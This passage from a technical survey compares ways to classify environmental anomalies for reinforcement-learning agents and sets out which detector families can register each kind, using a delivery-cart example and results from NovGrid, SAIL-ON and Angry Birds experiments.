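The division between static and moving scenery has less support. In the hard versions, the scores for new colours and a moving background differed by at most 4 points for each of the five methods in the table. Someone predicting how these policies would perform could reasonably treat both as irrelevant scenery. Placing the moving background in the dynamics class also groups it with the carpet, which changes what the cart's commands do.

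Taken literally, the rule also makes an anomaly's class depend on its timing, which Wibowo and colleagues wanted to keep separate. A poster that is there when the run begins is part of the initial state, but the same poster hung partway through belongs to the dynamics because the appearance changes during the run.

The difficulty is that an anomaly's class depends on how the state is defined, so two researchers who agree on all the facts could put the same ladder in different classes. If the state consists only of the cart's position and load, the ladder across metre 6 changes the transition rule. If the state lists every object in the corridor, the ladder changes only the starting state, because the rule that obstacles block the cart stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues generally use the broader definition, and class altered mazes and relocated hazards as initial-state shifts.

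This choice also affects their survey of earlier work. Among 11 selected studies, they found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. But one study changed the background colours of a pole-balancing task and a racing game. They class this as an initial-state shift, while the two-class scheme would class it as corrupted sensing.

A change can also fall into several classes at once. When testers replace a robot's arm with a different model, the robot looks different and moves differently in response to the same command. All seven methods tested this way lost roughly 75% to 84% of their training return, and the results can't show how much of the loss came from the new appearance.

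### One hidden context instead of separate classes

Müller and colleagues, including Haider, avoid these boundary problems by defining detection through a single hidden context. In their block contextual Markov decision process, the context covers both the dynamics and the observations. For the cart, one context might be "bare floor, counter accurate" and another "carpet, counter reads 2 metres too high". The detector only has to determine whether the current context is familiar, so it doesn't matter whether a ladder belongs to the initial state or to the dynamics, or whether two things changed at once.

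Müller and colleagues chose this model partly because it doesn't divide the agent's operation into episodes. This gives it an advantage over a scheme with an initial-state class. A cart that runs for months without a reset has only one initial state, so such a scheme has to put anything that later appears in the cart's corridor into another class.

They also distrust anomalies that a tester can specify easily, and would prefer tests that use anomalies too complex to foresee, such as occasional road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs. Developers can anticipate sensor noise and train a policy to withstand it, so detecting it may not be worth the trouble. A list of components gives testers convenient places to insert simple changes, and the default random disturbances in Robust-Gymnasium are Gaussian and uniform noise. But the changes don't have to be simple. The second robot arm in the same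 software is an environment disruption and is much harder to anticipate.

With a single context, an alarm doesn't identify the cause of the anomaly. This matters little for the first response, because Müller and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or switching to a more cautious policy, and neither requires knowing the cause. But when making the repair, a technician who knows only that the context is unfamiliar has no reason to check the counter before the floor. Müller and colleagues suggest that inferring the environment's causal structure might help explain an anomaly, but they leave that to future work.

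Besides rewards, their model leaves out changes such as the rounded policy, because the context does not affect how a computer runs the policy. It also assumes that the available data are enough to identify the context. If a familiar context and an unfamiliar one produce the same record, no detector that relies on the record can tell them apart.

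## Classes by entity: novel objects, actions and agents

Under the component scheme, the ladder in the cart's corridor can count as a new starting state or as changed dynamics, depending on how one defines the state. Researchers in open-world learning, who study agents in surroundings that nobody can fully list in advance, classify a change by the thing that is new, which may be an object, an action, a relation or another agent. They call the change a novelty. Some of them use "anomaly" more narrowly than this report does. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) reserve it for one-off events and count only permanent changes as novelties.

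### Objects, actions and solutions

In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) first separates the agent from its environment, treating everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, much as Sutton and Barto's textbook does.

Balloch then sorts changes in the environment along three dimensions. The first is whether the change affects objects or actions. An object novelty adds, removes or alters a thing such as a door or a key, while an action novelty alters when the agent's actions work or what they do. This division goes back to *NovGrid* (2022), a paper by Balloch and several colleagues that presented a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty. The second dimension separates changes to one entity's properties (unary) from changes in relations between entities (non-unary). The third is the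 effect on the best solution to the task. A barrier makes the best solution longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta leaves its length the same.

NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made novelties, one of which works in both directions and so fills two cells of the table.

| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unary | An unlocked door is now locked | The goal is somewhere else | A locked door is now unlocked |
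| Object, non-unary | A door needs two keys, not one | A door needs a different key | Lava no longer harms the agent |
| Action, unary | The agent must command "pick up" twice | The agent can handle only blue objects, where before it could handle only yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
| Action, non-unary | Commands no longer work every time | Carrying an item changes how the agent moves | "Forward" moves the agent two squares |

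The second dimension is hard to apply to actions. Balloch describes the longer reach as a change in a relation but lists it as unary. The faster "forward" is listed as non-unary, although it looks like a property of one action. Some overlap between the classes also remains. The carpet in the cart's corridor is a new object, but its effect resembles the action novelty in which commands no longer work every time.

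None of the eleven novelties corrupts a sensor. Balloch also assumes that the agent's task stays the same, which excludes changes to the reward for completing it.

### New to the world, the sensors or the agent

A sensor fault does have a place in the formal theory by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They compare the current state of the world, w′, with every state w that the agent has experienced. The current state is a world novelty if even the most similar earlier state differs from it by more than a threshold:

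min D(w, w′) > δ

An observation novelty meets the same test, applied to the observations that the sensors produce from the states. An "agent novelty" is an input that the agent itself classes as novel, not a new agent.

The combinations also have names. New pipes behind the corridor wall would be an imperceptible novelty for the cart, because they don't change its observations. A counter that jumps from 6 to 9 after one "forward" command, while the cart moves normally, would be a faux novelty, because only the observations are new. An ignored novelty is one that the agent fails to flag. Balloch presents his own classes as a more specific account of world novelties only.

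Someone has to choose the difference measure D for each task. For CartPole, the pole-balancing exercise, Boult and colleagues place the old world and the new one in the same observed state, apply the same action to both, and square the difference between the next observations. They average the result over the states that the old world's best agent encounters in the new world. If the cart's "forward" command moved it 2 metres instead of 1, a cart at metre 6 would reach metre 8 instead of metre 7, and the squared difference would be 1. The average over all these states is the prediction error of a perfect model of the old world, which a transition detector tries to estimate from the record.

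A large difference does not always harm the agent. In the CartPole tests, a stronger or weaker push on the cart increased the prediction error, but the agent balanced the pole just as well until the change became extreme. A constant sideways force increased the error and worsened the agent's performance. Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible action, and call a world novelty with minimal regret "managed". They call a novelty a "nuisance" if its regret calculated from the world differs sharply from its regret calculated from the observations. Balloch cites them but uses "nuisance" for changes that don't affect the best solution, which is closer to what they call "managed".

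### The eight levels of SAIL-ON

SAIL-ON is a research programme on novelty run by DARPA, the United States defence research agency. Its working group produced a hierarchy of eight levels, which Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, set out in three groups:

- Single entities: objects, other agents, and the actions of those other agents.
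- Multiple entities: relations, which are static, and interactions, which are dynamic.
- Complex phenomena: rules that affect every entity, the goals of other agents, and events that no agent directly causes.

Some of the SAIL-ON levels share names with Balloch's classes but differ in meaning. An "action" novelty in SAIL-ON concerns what other agents do, whereas in Balloch's scheme it concerns what the agent's own commands do. If the second cart stopped giving way at the door, SAIL-ON would class this under actions or goals. Balloch acknowledges that his scheme doesn't model such changes well. The SAIL-ON hierarchy has no level for the agent's own sensors or reward, and it doesn't record whether a change makes the task longer or shorter.

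The levels also vary somewhat between papers. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) swaps relations and interactions in its table and replaces "rules" with "environments", which covers elements that don't depend on any specific entity.

### What the classes indicate about relearning

A site manager preparing a corridor for the cart would list doors, ladders and other vehicles, not conditional probabilities. An entity class also gives a technician something to look for. "A different key opens the door" is a more useful report than "the transition dynamics have changed", and it shows that the agent has to relearn one errand while most of its route stays valid.

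A change's effect on solutions also matters for relearning. Balloch compared three learning agents on several NovGrid changes, with three runs per change: Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and trains inside it; WorldCloner, which adds explicit rules; and PPO, which uses no such model. When the door needed a different key, Dreamer adapted first and PPO last. When harmless lava became dangerous, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never regained its best performance. When dangerous lava became safe, Dreamer never found the shorter route across it, because the old route still worked and its results gave no sign of a shorter one. A detector that only monitors for falling performance would miss this change too.

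Gamage and colleagues tested all eight levels in a clone of Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They designed one novelty per level and combined each with five kinds of task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. Forty-seven volunteers played series of normal tasks followed by novel ones, and reported after each task whether they had noticed a novelty. The last column of the table gives the pass rate on the later half of the novel tasks for a DQN policy that was trained on the normal tasks and then frozen.

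| Level | Novelty | Series in which humans detected it correctly | Novel tasks until detection (humans) | Pass rate of the frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 1.03 | 65% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 95% | 1.05 | 6% |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 90% | 1.19 | 7% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 1.14 | 10% |
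| Relations | The slingshot is on the other side | 100% | 1.02 | 0% |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards | 96% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Goals | The updraught now pushes down | 92% | 1.12 | 7% |
| Events | A storm follows the first bird's death | 97% | 1.02 | 27% |

Each level was tested with only one novelty, so the pass rates are weak evidence about the levels themselves. A new colour is about the mildest object novelty possible, and a new object that blocked every shot would have produced a very different pass rate. Even the agents that kept learning almost never passed the tasks with the moved slingshot or reversed gravity. Gamage and colleagues attribute this to a built-in aiming program designed for normal conditions.

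The human volunteers were slowest to detect the stronger updraught, the magnetic wood and the reversed updraught, the three novelties that nobody can see before interacting with them. These belong to three different levels, so the hierarchy does not separate changes that are visible in advance from those that are not.

Some of the game-playing programs had their own detectors, which checked for a change in the pass rate. The best overall, Datalab, correctly detected the new colour in 65% of series, after nearly 8 novel tasks on average, and the stronger updraught in 44%, after about 10. These figures are hard to interpret because Gamage and colleagues deliberately gave the normal and novel tasks different solutions. They acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, since a program only has to detect that its usual solution has stopped working. In the colour test, Datalab may have reacted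 to the new layout rather than the colour.

Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure for generating novelties is incomplete, because a fixed set of worlds and changes is itself a closed world. This objection applies to any list of entity classes, so good results on all eleven NovGrid novelties, or on all eight levels, would not guarantee good results on a novelty outside the list.

### Where a new object fits in the decision process

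If the rule that Wibowo and colleagues use for scenery is applied to objects, a fixed ladder belongs to the initial state and a moving one to the transition dynamics. If no existing state can describe the object, a modeller can add states such as "ladder at metre 6". This changes the set of states, which is one of the five elements in the older scheme by Haider and colleagues.

Adding states on paper does not change the deployed cart's inputs. Its proximity sensor registers the ladder only as an obstacle. In training, a loaded cart was never blocked at metre 5, so a marginal-state detector, which scores each observation by itself, could detect the ladder as soon as the cart arrived there. But if someone left the ladder in the open doorway at metre 4, the cart would stop at metre 3 with exactly the same readings as for a shut door. The detector would then miss the ladder, even though its class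 is the same in both places.

### Two doors

A door can change in how it looks or how it works. Suppose the cart has a camera and the timer keeps the door shut for 20 steps at a time. Decorators paint the grey door red but leave the timer alone. In another building with an identical corridor and cart, a locksmith replaces the door with one that looks the same but stays shut until someone turns a key.

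The red door is harmless, but a marginal-state detector that scores camera images would detect it in the first image that shows it. A transition detector that predicts the next image would also detect it, because it would have predicted a grey door. A transition detector that predicts only the counter, the load switch and the proximity sensor would never detect the paint, and this would not harm the cart.

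The locked door stops deliveries, but every image of it is familiar, so the marginal-state detector never detects it. A transition detector that checks one step at a time does little better, because in training a shut door was still shut one step later 19 times out of 20, so it predicts another blocked reading. The detector has to track how long the cart has been waiting. Leaving the second cart aside, the 21st blocked reading in a row is the first recorded event that could not have happened in training. If the cart opened the door itself by pressing a button that had always worked, one failed press would be enough to reveal the anomaly.

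| | Red door on the old timer | Identical door that needs a key |
|---|---|---|
| Balloch's classes | Object, delta | Object, barrier if the cart can get a key |
| SAIL-ON level | Objects | Objects, or relations between door and key |
| Sensing or dynamics | Corrupted sensing | Changed dynamics |
| Component | Initial-state distribution | Transition dynamics, or initial-state distribution if the state records locks |
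| Marginal-state detector on images | Registers it at first sight | Never registers it |
| Transition detector with memory | Registers it at first sight if it predicts images | Registers it at the 21st blocked reading |

Both doors are novel objects, so the entity class alone doesn't show which detector is suitable or how urgent the alarm is. The two-class scheme separates them better. Balloch's third dimension also separates them, but only if the cart can get a key. If it can't, no solution remains, so the case doesn't count as a barrier, which by definition leaves a longer solution.

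The red door might not count as a novelty under the theory of Boult and colleagues, which allows two different things to have a dissimilarity of zero if their difference is irrelevant to the task. A designer who chose such a measure would save the technician an unnecessary trip, but would have to know in advance that a door's colour never matters. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too early what matters to a task.

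### Detecting changed objects with a world model

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested detectors on a similar pair of changes, one to how things look and one to how they work. Their detector uses a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next. The model they mainly used, DreamerV2, compresses each camera image x into a code z and keeps a summary h of what has happened so far. The detector treats an image as normal as long as

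KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

Here h₀ is an empty history, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left side is the model's surprise, which is how much the new image changes its prediction from history. The right side is how much the image helps the model when it has no history. Because the alarm threshold comes from the model, nobody has to set it by hand.

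As a simplified example, suppose z can only mean "open" or "shut", and the agent has just used the correct key. The model gives "open" a probability of 0.98 from history alone and 0.5 with neither history nor image. It gives whatever the image shows a probability of 0.95 from the image alone and 0.99 from the image and history together. If the door opens, the surprise is 0.003 and the right side is 0.61, so the detector raises no alarm. If the door stays shut, the right side is still 0.61 but the surprise rises to 3.8, so the detector raises an alarm. An image of a shut door is ordinary, but the model did not predict one after the agent used the correct key.

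In the main door experiments, an agent learned to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Zollicoffer and colleagues then ran its frozen policy for 300 episodes in each of several altered versions of the environment. They compared their bound with two other detectors, whose thresholds they tuned for each environment. PP-MARE compares the image predicted before an observation with the one reconstructed after it. RIQN, the detector that Danesh and Fern used, adds up the prediction errors of several models over time.

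| | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate with no change | At most 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| AUROC: the correct key no longer opens the door | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| AUROC: the door is missing | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.600 |
| AUROC: lava has appeared | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |

The broken door is the closest counterpart to the cart's locked door, and two of the three detectors ranked it well. All three did only moderately well on the lava, although it is a visible new object. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted reconstruction errors like those PP-MARE uses, with and without lava, and concluded that no threshold would separate the two. At least on this grid, a conspicuous new object was not always easier to detect than a familiar one that had stopped working.

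Every detector had an average delay of under a fifth of a step for the missing door and the lava, but Zollicoffer and colleagues count the delay from the first step at which the agent could observe the novelty. An operator would also count the hours before the cart reaches a changed door. RIQN's short delays also mean little here, because its false positive rate was 52% when nothing had changed.

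One Atari counterpart to the red door is a variant of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, in which the cars have new colours. The KL bound detected this change almost immediately, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. In a variant of Boxing in which one of the boxer's arms no longer works, detection took 53 steps on average, with an AUROC of 0.708. With a transformer-based world model in place of DreamerV2, the AUROC for the recoloured cars fell to 0.876 and the average delay rose to almost 3 steps.

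### The far side of a familiar door

A world model learns only from what the policy encounters. On the small grid, the trained agent always went through the door from left to right and did not look back. When it later saw the door from the far side, the detector flagged the view as novel, although the door had not changed.

Zollicoffer and colleagues measured the effect by disabling the goal and counting only the agent's interactions with this fake goal as truly novel. The KL bound reached an accuracy of 0.49, partly because it flagged the doorway. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after they trained the agent from both sides of the grid. They leave open whether flagging the doorway was an error, since the view was new to the agent, but it was a false alarm under the definition of an anomaly used here. The remedy is limited because it relied on someone anticipating which view would be missing, and Zollicoffer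 and colleagues define novelties as changes that could not be anticipated during the agent's training.

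## What each family of detectors can see

The anomalies a detector can register depend first on which part of the record it uses, and only then on the quality of its model. Every image of the locked door was familiar, so no detector that scored single images could register the anomaly, however good its model.

### Why an unchanged input gives an AUROC of 0.5

A detector computes its score from an input, which is some part of the record, such as the latest observation or the last ten. If an anomaly leaves the probability distribution of that input unchanged, the distribution of the score is unchanged too. An anomalous score is then as likely to be above a normal one as below it, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever model the detector uses.

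Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this for programs that rank stocks. A second program uses each stock's features to estimate how wrong its ranking is likely to be. If the relation between features and returns changes but the distribution of features doesn't, no way of pooling these estimates can beat chance at detecting the change. Sanderink also tested pooling on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Pooling the estimates for 10,000 corrupted photographs gave an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.5 when only the correct labels changed. Sanderink acknowledges that the basic limit was already known from research on data streams.

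The argument requires the whole input to keep its joint distribution, which can change even when each part looks normal by itself. If the cart's wheel counter lags one step behind, each reading is about as common as before, but the first "forward" command after loading no longer changes the reading. A detector that uses single readings misses the lag, while one that uses readings and commands together can detect it.

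The normal and anomalous steps must also come from the same stage of a run. Haider and colleagues tested detectors on pole balancing and on Pusher, a robot-arm task, where every run starts with a short, unusual phase before the robot settles. Several detectors gave the normal steps in this phase higher anomaly scores than later, mildly disturbed steps, so their AUROCs fell well below 0.5.

### How far a small change in the input can help

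Most anomalies change the input at least slightly. The total variation distance (TV) measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A "forward" command fails with probability 0.02 on the old floor and 0.5 on the carpet, so the TV for the outcome of a single command is 0.48.

TV limits the AUROC of every detector that uses the input:

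AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives this bound from the fact that "the score exceeds the threshold" is an event, so at any threshold the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. The detection rate also can't exceed 1, so at a false alarm rate of x it is at most the smaller of x + TV and 1. The area under that line is the right side of the formula. With TV = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even a very large network can't be a good detector if its input changes this little.

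For one command on the carpet, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.865, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.74 because a single command can only succeed or fail. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the formula as an equality for the best possible detector, though the carpet example shows that it is only an upper bound.

A longer input can raise the limit. TV between ten commands on the old floor and ten on the carpet is about 0.97, and counting the failures gives an AUROC of about 0.998. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* uses the same effect to argue that enough independent samples can separate two sources that differ only slightly. But if observation sequences of every length have exactly the same distribution before and after onset, TV stays at 0 however long the input is.

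### Detectors that score one observation

The simplest marginal-state detector computes the Mahalanobis distance of a single observation x:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the normal observations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. If the cart's normal readings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, their mean would be 5 and their variance 10. Without λ, a reading of 10 would score (10 − 5)²/10 = 2.5, the highest score of any normal reading. If the counter jumped by 2 metres while the cart stood at the bay, the reading of 12 would score 4.9, and the detector could register the fault at once. If the cart stood at metre 6, the same jump would give a reading of 8, which would score only 0.9, within the normal range.

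The formula assumes that normal data form one cloud around the mean. If all the training data came from the two ends of the corridor, a reading of 5 would get the lowest possible score, although no training reading came near it. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on each of the n training observations and adding up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), score = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

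K is the shape of the bump, h its width, d the number of readings in an observation, and ε a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method becomes less reliable as d grows, because the training points lie further apart.

An autoencoder uses one neural network, f, to compress an observation and a second, g, to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the error ‖x − g(f(x))‖², which should be small for the normal data used in training. Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can also rebuild some anomalous observations well, so it may miss a change that is present in its input.

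All three detectors miss the carpet at first. The cart moves more slowly along the whole corridor, so it still produces the same readings in roughly the same proportions. The detectors would also miss a gust of wind that a skilled policy corrected before the robot reached an unusual position.

A detector's family depends more on its input than on its formula. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, becomes a simple transition detector when applied to the state, action and next state together. Haider and colleagues made the same change to a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples. The change clearly helped with strong disturbances in pole balancing but made little difference in three other tasks.

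### Uncertainty in the policy or value network

Some detectors use the agent's own networks. A policy network gives each action a probability, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the policy is:

H = −Σₐ π(a | o) log₂ π(a | o)

If the cart's policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.99 and "wait" 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Other detectors use a value network, which estimates the total future reward from a state, and measure how much several such estimates vary.

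Unless the networks have memory, these scores depend only on the current observation, so they share every blind spot of the marginal-state detectors. They can also miss a strange observation if the networks remain confident, and give a normal one a high score if two actions are equally good.

Prashant and colleagues explain that these detectors miss changed dynamics because a value network learns its confidence from the training environment. If the physics changes, a transition may be very improbable under the old dynamics even though the network is still confident about the value of the state where it began. The cart's policy would choose "forward" on the carpet with the same confidence as on the bare floor.

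### Windows of observations

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, uses the last ten observations. It treats each dimension, such as the counter or the load switch, as a separate time series. For each series, it computes many standard features, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between a value and earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores the features. This algorithm cuts the training data at random values until each point stands alone, and gives a new point a higher score if fewer cuts separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores across all dimensions.

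A window of counter readings can reveal the carpet even without a record of the commands. Away from the door, the counter normally changes at almost every step, as in 6, 7, 8. On the carpet, it might repeat values more often, as in 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8.

DEXTER misses some anomalies because it leaves out the actions and treats each dimension separately. Suppose the loaded cart is waiting at metre 3 and the motor fails just as the door opens. For the next ten steps the counter reads 3, as it often does in front of a shut door. The proximity sensor registers a clear way, as it does along most of the corridor, and the load switch registers a parcel. Each series is familiar on its own, but in training the cart never stood still for ten steps with a clear way ahead and a parcel on board. Nasvytis and colleagues leave features that span several dimensions to future work.

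### Comparing the next state with a prediction

Transition detectors check what happened after an action. PEDM, the "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model" of Haider and colleagues, trains five neural networks on normal transitions. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a bell curve for every number in the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each network's prediction and compares all 1,000 with the next state it observes. The score is the smallest error:

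score = minₘ,ₖ ‖s′ − ŝ′⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Here m identifies the network and k the sample. Haider and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of dimensions, which doesn't affect the ranking. They take the minimum because one good prediction is enough to make a transition look normal.

Detectors benefit greatly from using the agent's action when the policy is good at correcting disturbances. In one set of pole-balancing tests, even strong disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only about 2%. The pole stayed in familiar positions, so detectors that scored only the states had little evidence of a disturbance. But each push on the cart still had an unexpected result, which a transition detector could register.

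A detector can still miss a change that its input contains, depending on how it computes the score. After "forward" at metre 6, a perfect model of the delivery cart would place about 20 of 1,000 samples at metre 6, because the command sometimes fails in training. A failure on the carpet would match one of these samples and score zero. Scoring the outcome by −log p(s′ | s, a) instead would give a failure 3.9 and a success 0.02. PEDM's bell curves can't represent two separate outcomes, so in this example its cruder prediction would also give a failure a high score.

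If a counter starts reading 2 metres too high, the detector can register the fault only when it begins. The reading might jump from 6 to 9 after one "forward", when the model predicts 7. The next reading is 10, as the model predicts from 9 and "forward". If the fault had begun before the record did, there would be no jump to find.

One-step detectors can also miss patterns that take longer to appear. In the simplest correlated-noise test by Nasvytis and colleagues, the observation is pure noise, with each value independent of the others until the anomaly begins. In one version, each value then depends on the value two steps earlier. Neighbouring values remain independent, so a pair of them has the same distribution as before, and no detector that uses only such pairs can beat chance. PEDM's AUROC was 0.50. In the other version, each value depends on the one just before it, so the pairs do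 change, but PEDM still reached only 0.51. The previous value was useless for prediction in training, so a well-trained model makes the same prediction whatever that value is. The score then depends only on the new value, whose distribution hasn't changed. DEXTER, which uses a ten-step window, reached 0.83 in the first version and 0.89 in the second.

A normal transition can also produce a large prediction error if it is hard to predict, as when a lander's legs touch the ground. ACTI, the irreversibility detector of Mittag and colleagues, uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the action. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-probabilities, compares it with the normal value for that time step, and averages the deviations over 20 steps. The backward model did not significantly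 improve AUROC, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging.

### What the guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues use conditional autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state conditioned on the previous state. The autoencoders don't take the action as input, but this matters little if the frozen policy always chooses the same action for the same observation. A high reconstruction error can mean that the dynamics have changed or that the transition was rare in training.

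Prashant and colleagues collect errors from the training environment, pick a number δ between 0 and 1, and set the threshold so that a fraction δ of these errors fall below it. The detector raises an alarm if all of its autoencoders produce errors at or above the threshold. According to them, this guarantees that it detects at least a fraction 1 − δ of the anomalies.

The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because a detector can meet it without distinguishing anomalous transitions from normal ones. With a single autoencoder and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so the detector flags about 95% of normal transitions. If an anomaly left the distribution of errors unchanged, the detector would also flag about 95% of anomalous transitions, meeting the guaranteed rate with an AUROC of 0.5. If a stuck sensor made the next observation easier to reconstruct, the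 detection rate could fall below 95%. Normal data are enough to set the false alarm rate, but guaranteeing a detection rate also requires an assumption about the anomalies. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders to reduce it.

### Disagreement between models

Ensemble disagreement looks much like PEDM, because it also trains several models to predict the next state. But it scores only how far their predictions lie apart:

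score = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ′⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄′‖²

M is the number of models, ŝ′⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of model m, and s̄′ is the average prediction. At each step, the detector uses only the current state and the action, not the observed next state, s′.

On the carpet, the cart commands "forward" at metre 6. Five models might predict 6.97, 6.98, 6.98, 6.99 and 6.98, so their disagreement, which is the detector's score, is tiny. The cart then stays at metre 6, but the detector never compares this result with the predictions. At the next step the state and the command are the same, so the score is the same. It can stay low all day, because the cart never leaves the situations on which the models agree.

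Changed dynamics can raise the disagreement score only after they take the agent somewhere unfamiliar. For example, a lander whose engine has become too strong may reach speeds that were rare in training, where the models may give different answers.

Haider and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using the same trained models. In pole balancing, prediction error reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the variance of the predictions reached 0.49. They suggest that variance did poorly because the models often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. This may well happen, but variance would miss a changed transition from a familiar state even if every model's uncertainty were perfect.

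### Unfamiliar pairs of state and action

A transition detector can miss an agent that has entered unfamiliar states if the detector's model still predicts well there. If the cart's training included only trips carrying parcels towards the bay, driving back with a parcel would be new. The cart's counter would still fall by 1 metre per command, so the prediction error might stay near zero.

Mittag and colleagues address this gap with an occupancy score. They join each state and action into one list of numbers and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the pairs in normal runs. Like disagreement, this score doesn't use the next state, so it detects changed dynamics only once the agent reaches unusual state-action pairs.

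Adding the action to the observation gives a detector no new information if the policy has no memory and always picks the same action for the same observation, because the observation then determines the action. The action does add information if the policy has memory, chooses at random, or runs on a chip that changes its choices. Mittag and colleagues found no discernible benefit from adding the occupancy score to ACTI in their tests.

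### Rewards and the actions of others

A reward residual compares the reward in the record with the one that a model predicts for the transition:

residual = r − r̂(s, a, s′)

When the dispatcher moves the delivery bay, the cart still unloads at metre 10. The model predicts a reward of 1, the cart earns 0, and the residual is −1. None of the detectors described so far can detect this change, because a frozen policy that doesn't receive rewards as input behaves as before, and every observation, command and transition keeps its distribution. The reward residual works only if the record contains rewards, and only for transitions that the agent makes.

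The reward residual can also reveal a sensor fault indirectly. When the faulty counter makes the cart unload too early, the model predicts a reward of 1 but the cart earns 0. The residual stays at zero on the carpet, because each completed transition there still earns its usual reward.

A detector can score another agent's actions in a similar way. A model q learns what the other agent normally does in each situation, and an action b after a history h scores −log q(b | h). If the second cart gave way 99 times in 100 in training, giving way scores 0.01 and driving straight through scores 4.6. The record must show which action the other agent took, so the delivery cart would need a camera or a message from the second cart.

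### Adding up weak evidence

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, turns a series of weak signals into a stronger one. Mittag and colleagues give its usual form:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

The signal eₜ can be a prediction error, a reward residual or another score. Its normal average is ν, and k is a small allowance that keeps the sum near zero in normal conditions. For the carpet, let eₜ be 1 when "forward" fails and 0 when it works, with ν = 0.02 and k = 0.2. Each failure adds 0.78 and each success subtracts 0.22, but the sum never falls below zero. On the carpet, the sum rises by 0.28 per command on average, so it passes 3 after roughly 11 commands. On the old floor, the average change before applying the zero limit is −0.2, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

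A cumulative sum adds no information to the series of scores. If the dispatcher moves the bay, a cumulative sum of prediction errors behaves exactly as before, even after a million steps. But a cumulative sum can use the order of the scores. On the carpet, the cart stays longer near the ends of the corridor, where Mahalanobis scores are high, so the sum can climb further even though each reading is about as common as before.

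In the stock-market study, Sanderink found that pooled error estimates stayed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on bad trading days. A cumulative sum reached 0.796 when its signal compared the rankings with returns already observed. The improvement depended on including outcomes in the input, which accumulation alone cannot do.

### The families against five types of anomaly

The table applies to a frozen policy that doesn't use rewards. "Can see" means the anomaly can change the detector's score directly, under the condition given. "Only through later consequences" means the anomaly must first lead the agent, or another agent, into an unusual situation. Cumulative sums have no row because their entries would depend on the score they add up.

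| Family | Corrupted sensor | Changed dynamics | Changed reward | New object | Changed behaviour of another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-state detectors | Can see, if single readings become unusual | Only through later consequences: the agent must reach unusual states | Cannot see: observations stay the same | Can see, if the object produces unusual readings | Only through later consequences: the agents must reach unusual positions |
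| Policy or value uncertainty | Can see, if the false reading makes the network uncertain | Only through later consequences: the agent must reach states where the network is uncertain | Cannot see: the frozen network gets the same observations | Can see, if the object makes the network uncertain | Only through later consequences: the new positions must make the network uncertain |
| Window features | Can see, if readings form an unusual pattern | Can see, if the agent's motion forms an unusual pattern | Cannot see: the pattern of observations stays the same | Can see, if the object changes the pattern of readings | Can see, if the readings show the other agent's movements or their effects |
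| Transition detectors, including Prashant and colleagues' autoencoders | Can see, if a reading doesn't fit the previous one | Can see: actions have unexpected results | Cannot see: transitions stay the same | Can see, if the object blocks the agent or changes a predicted reading | Can see, if the other agent's action changes the observed next state |
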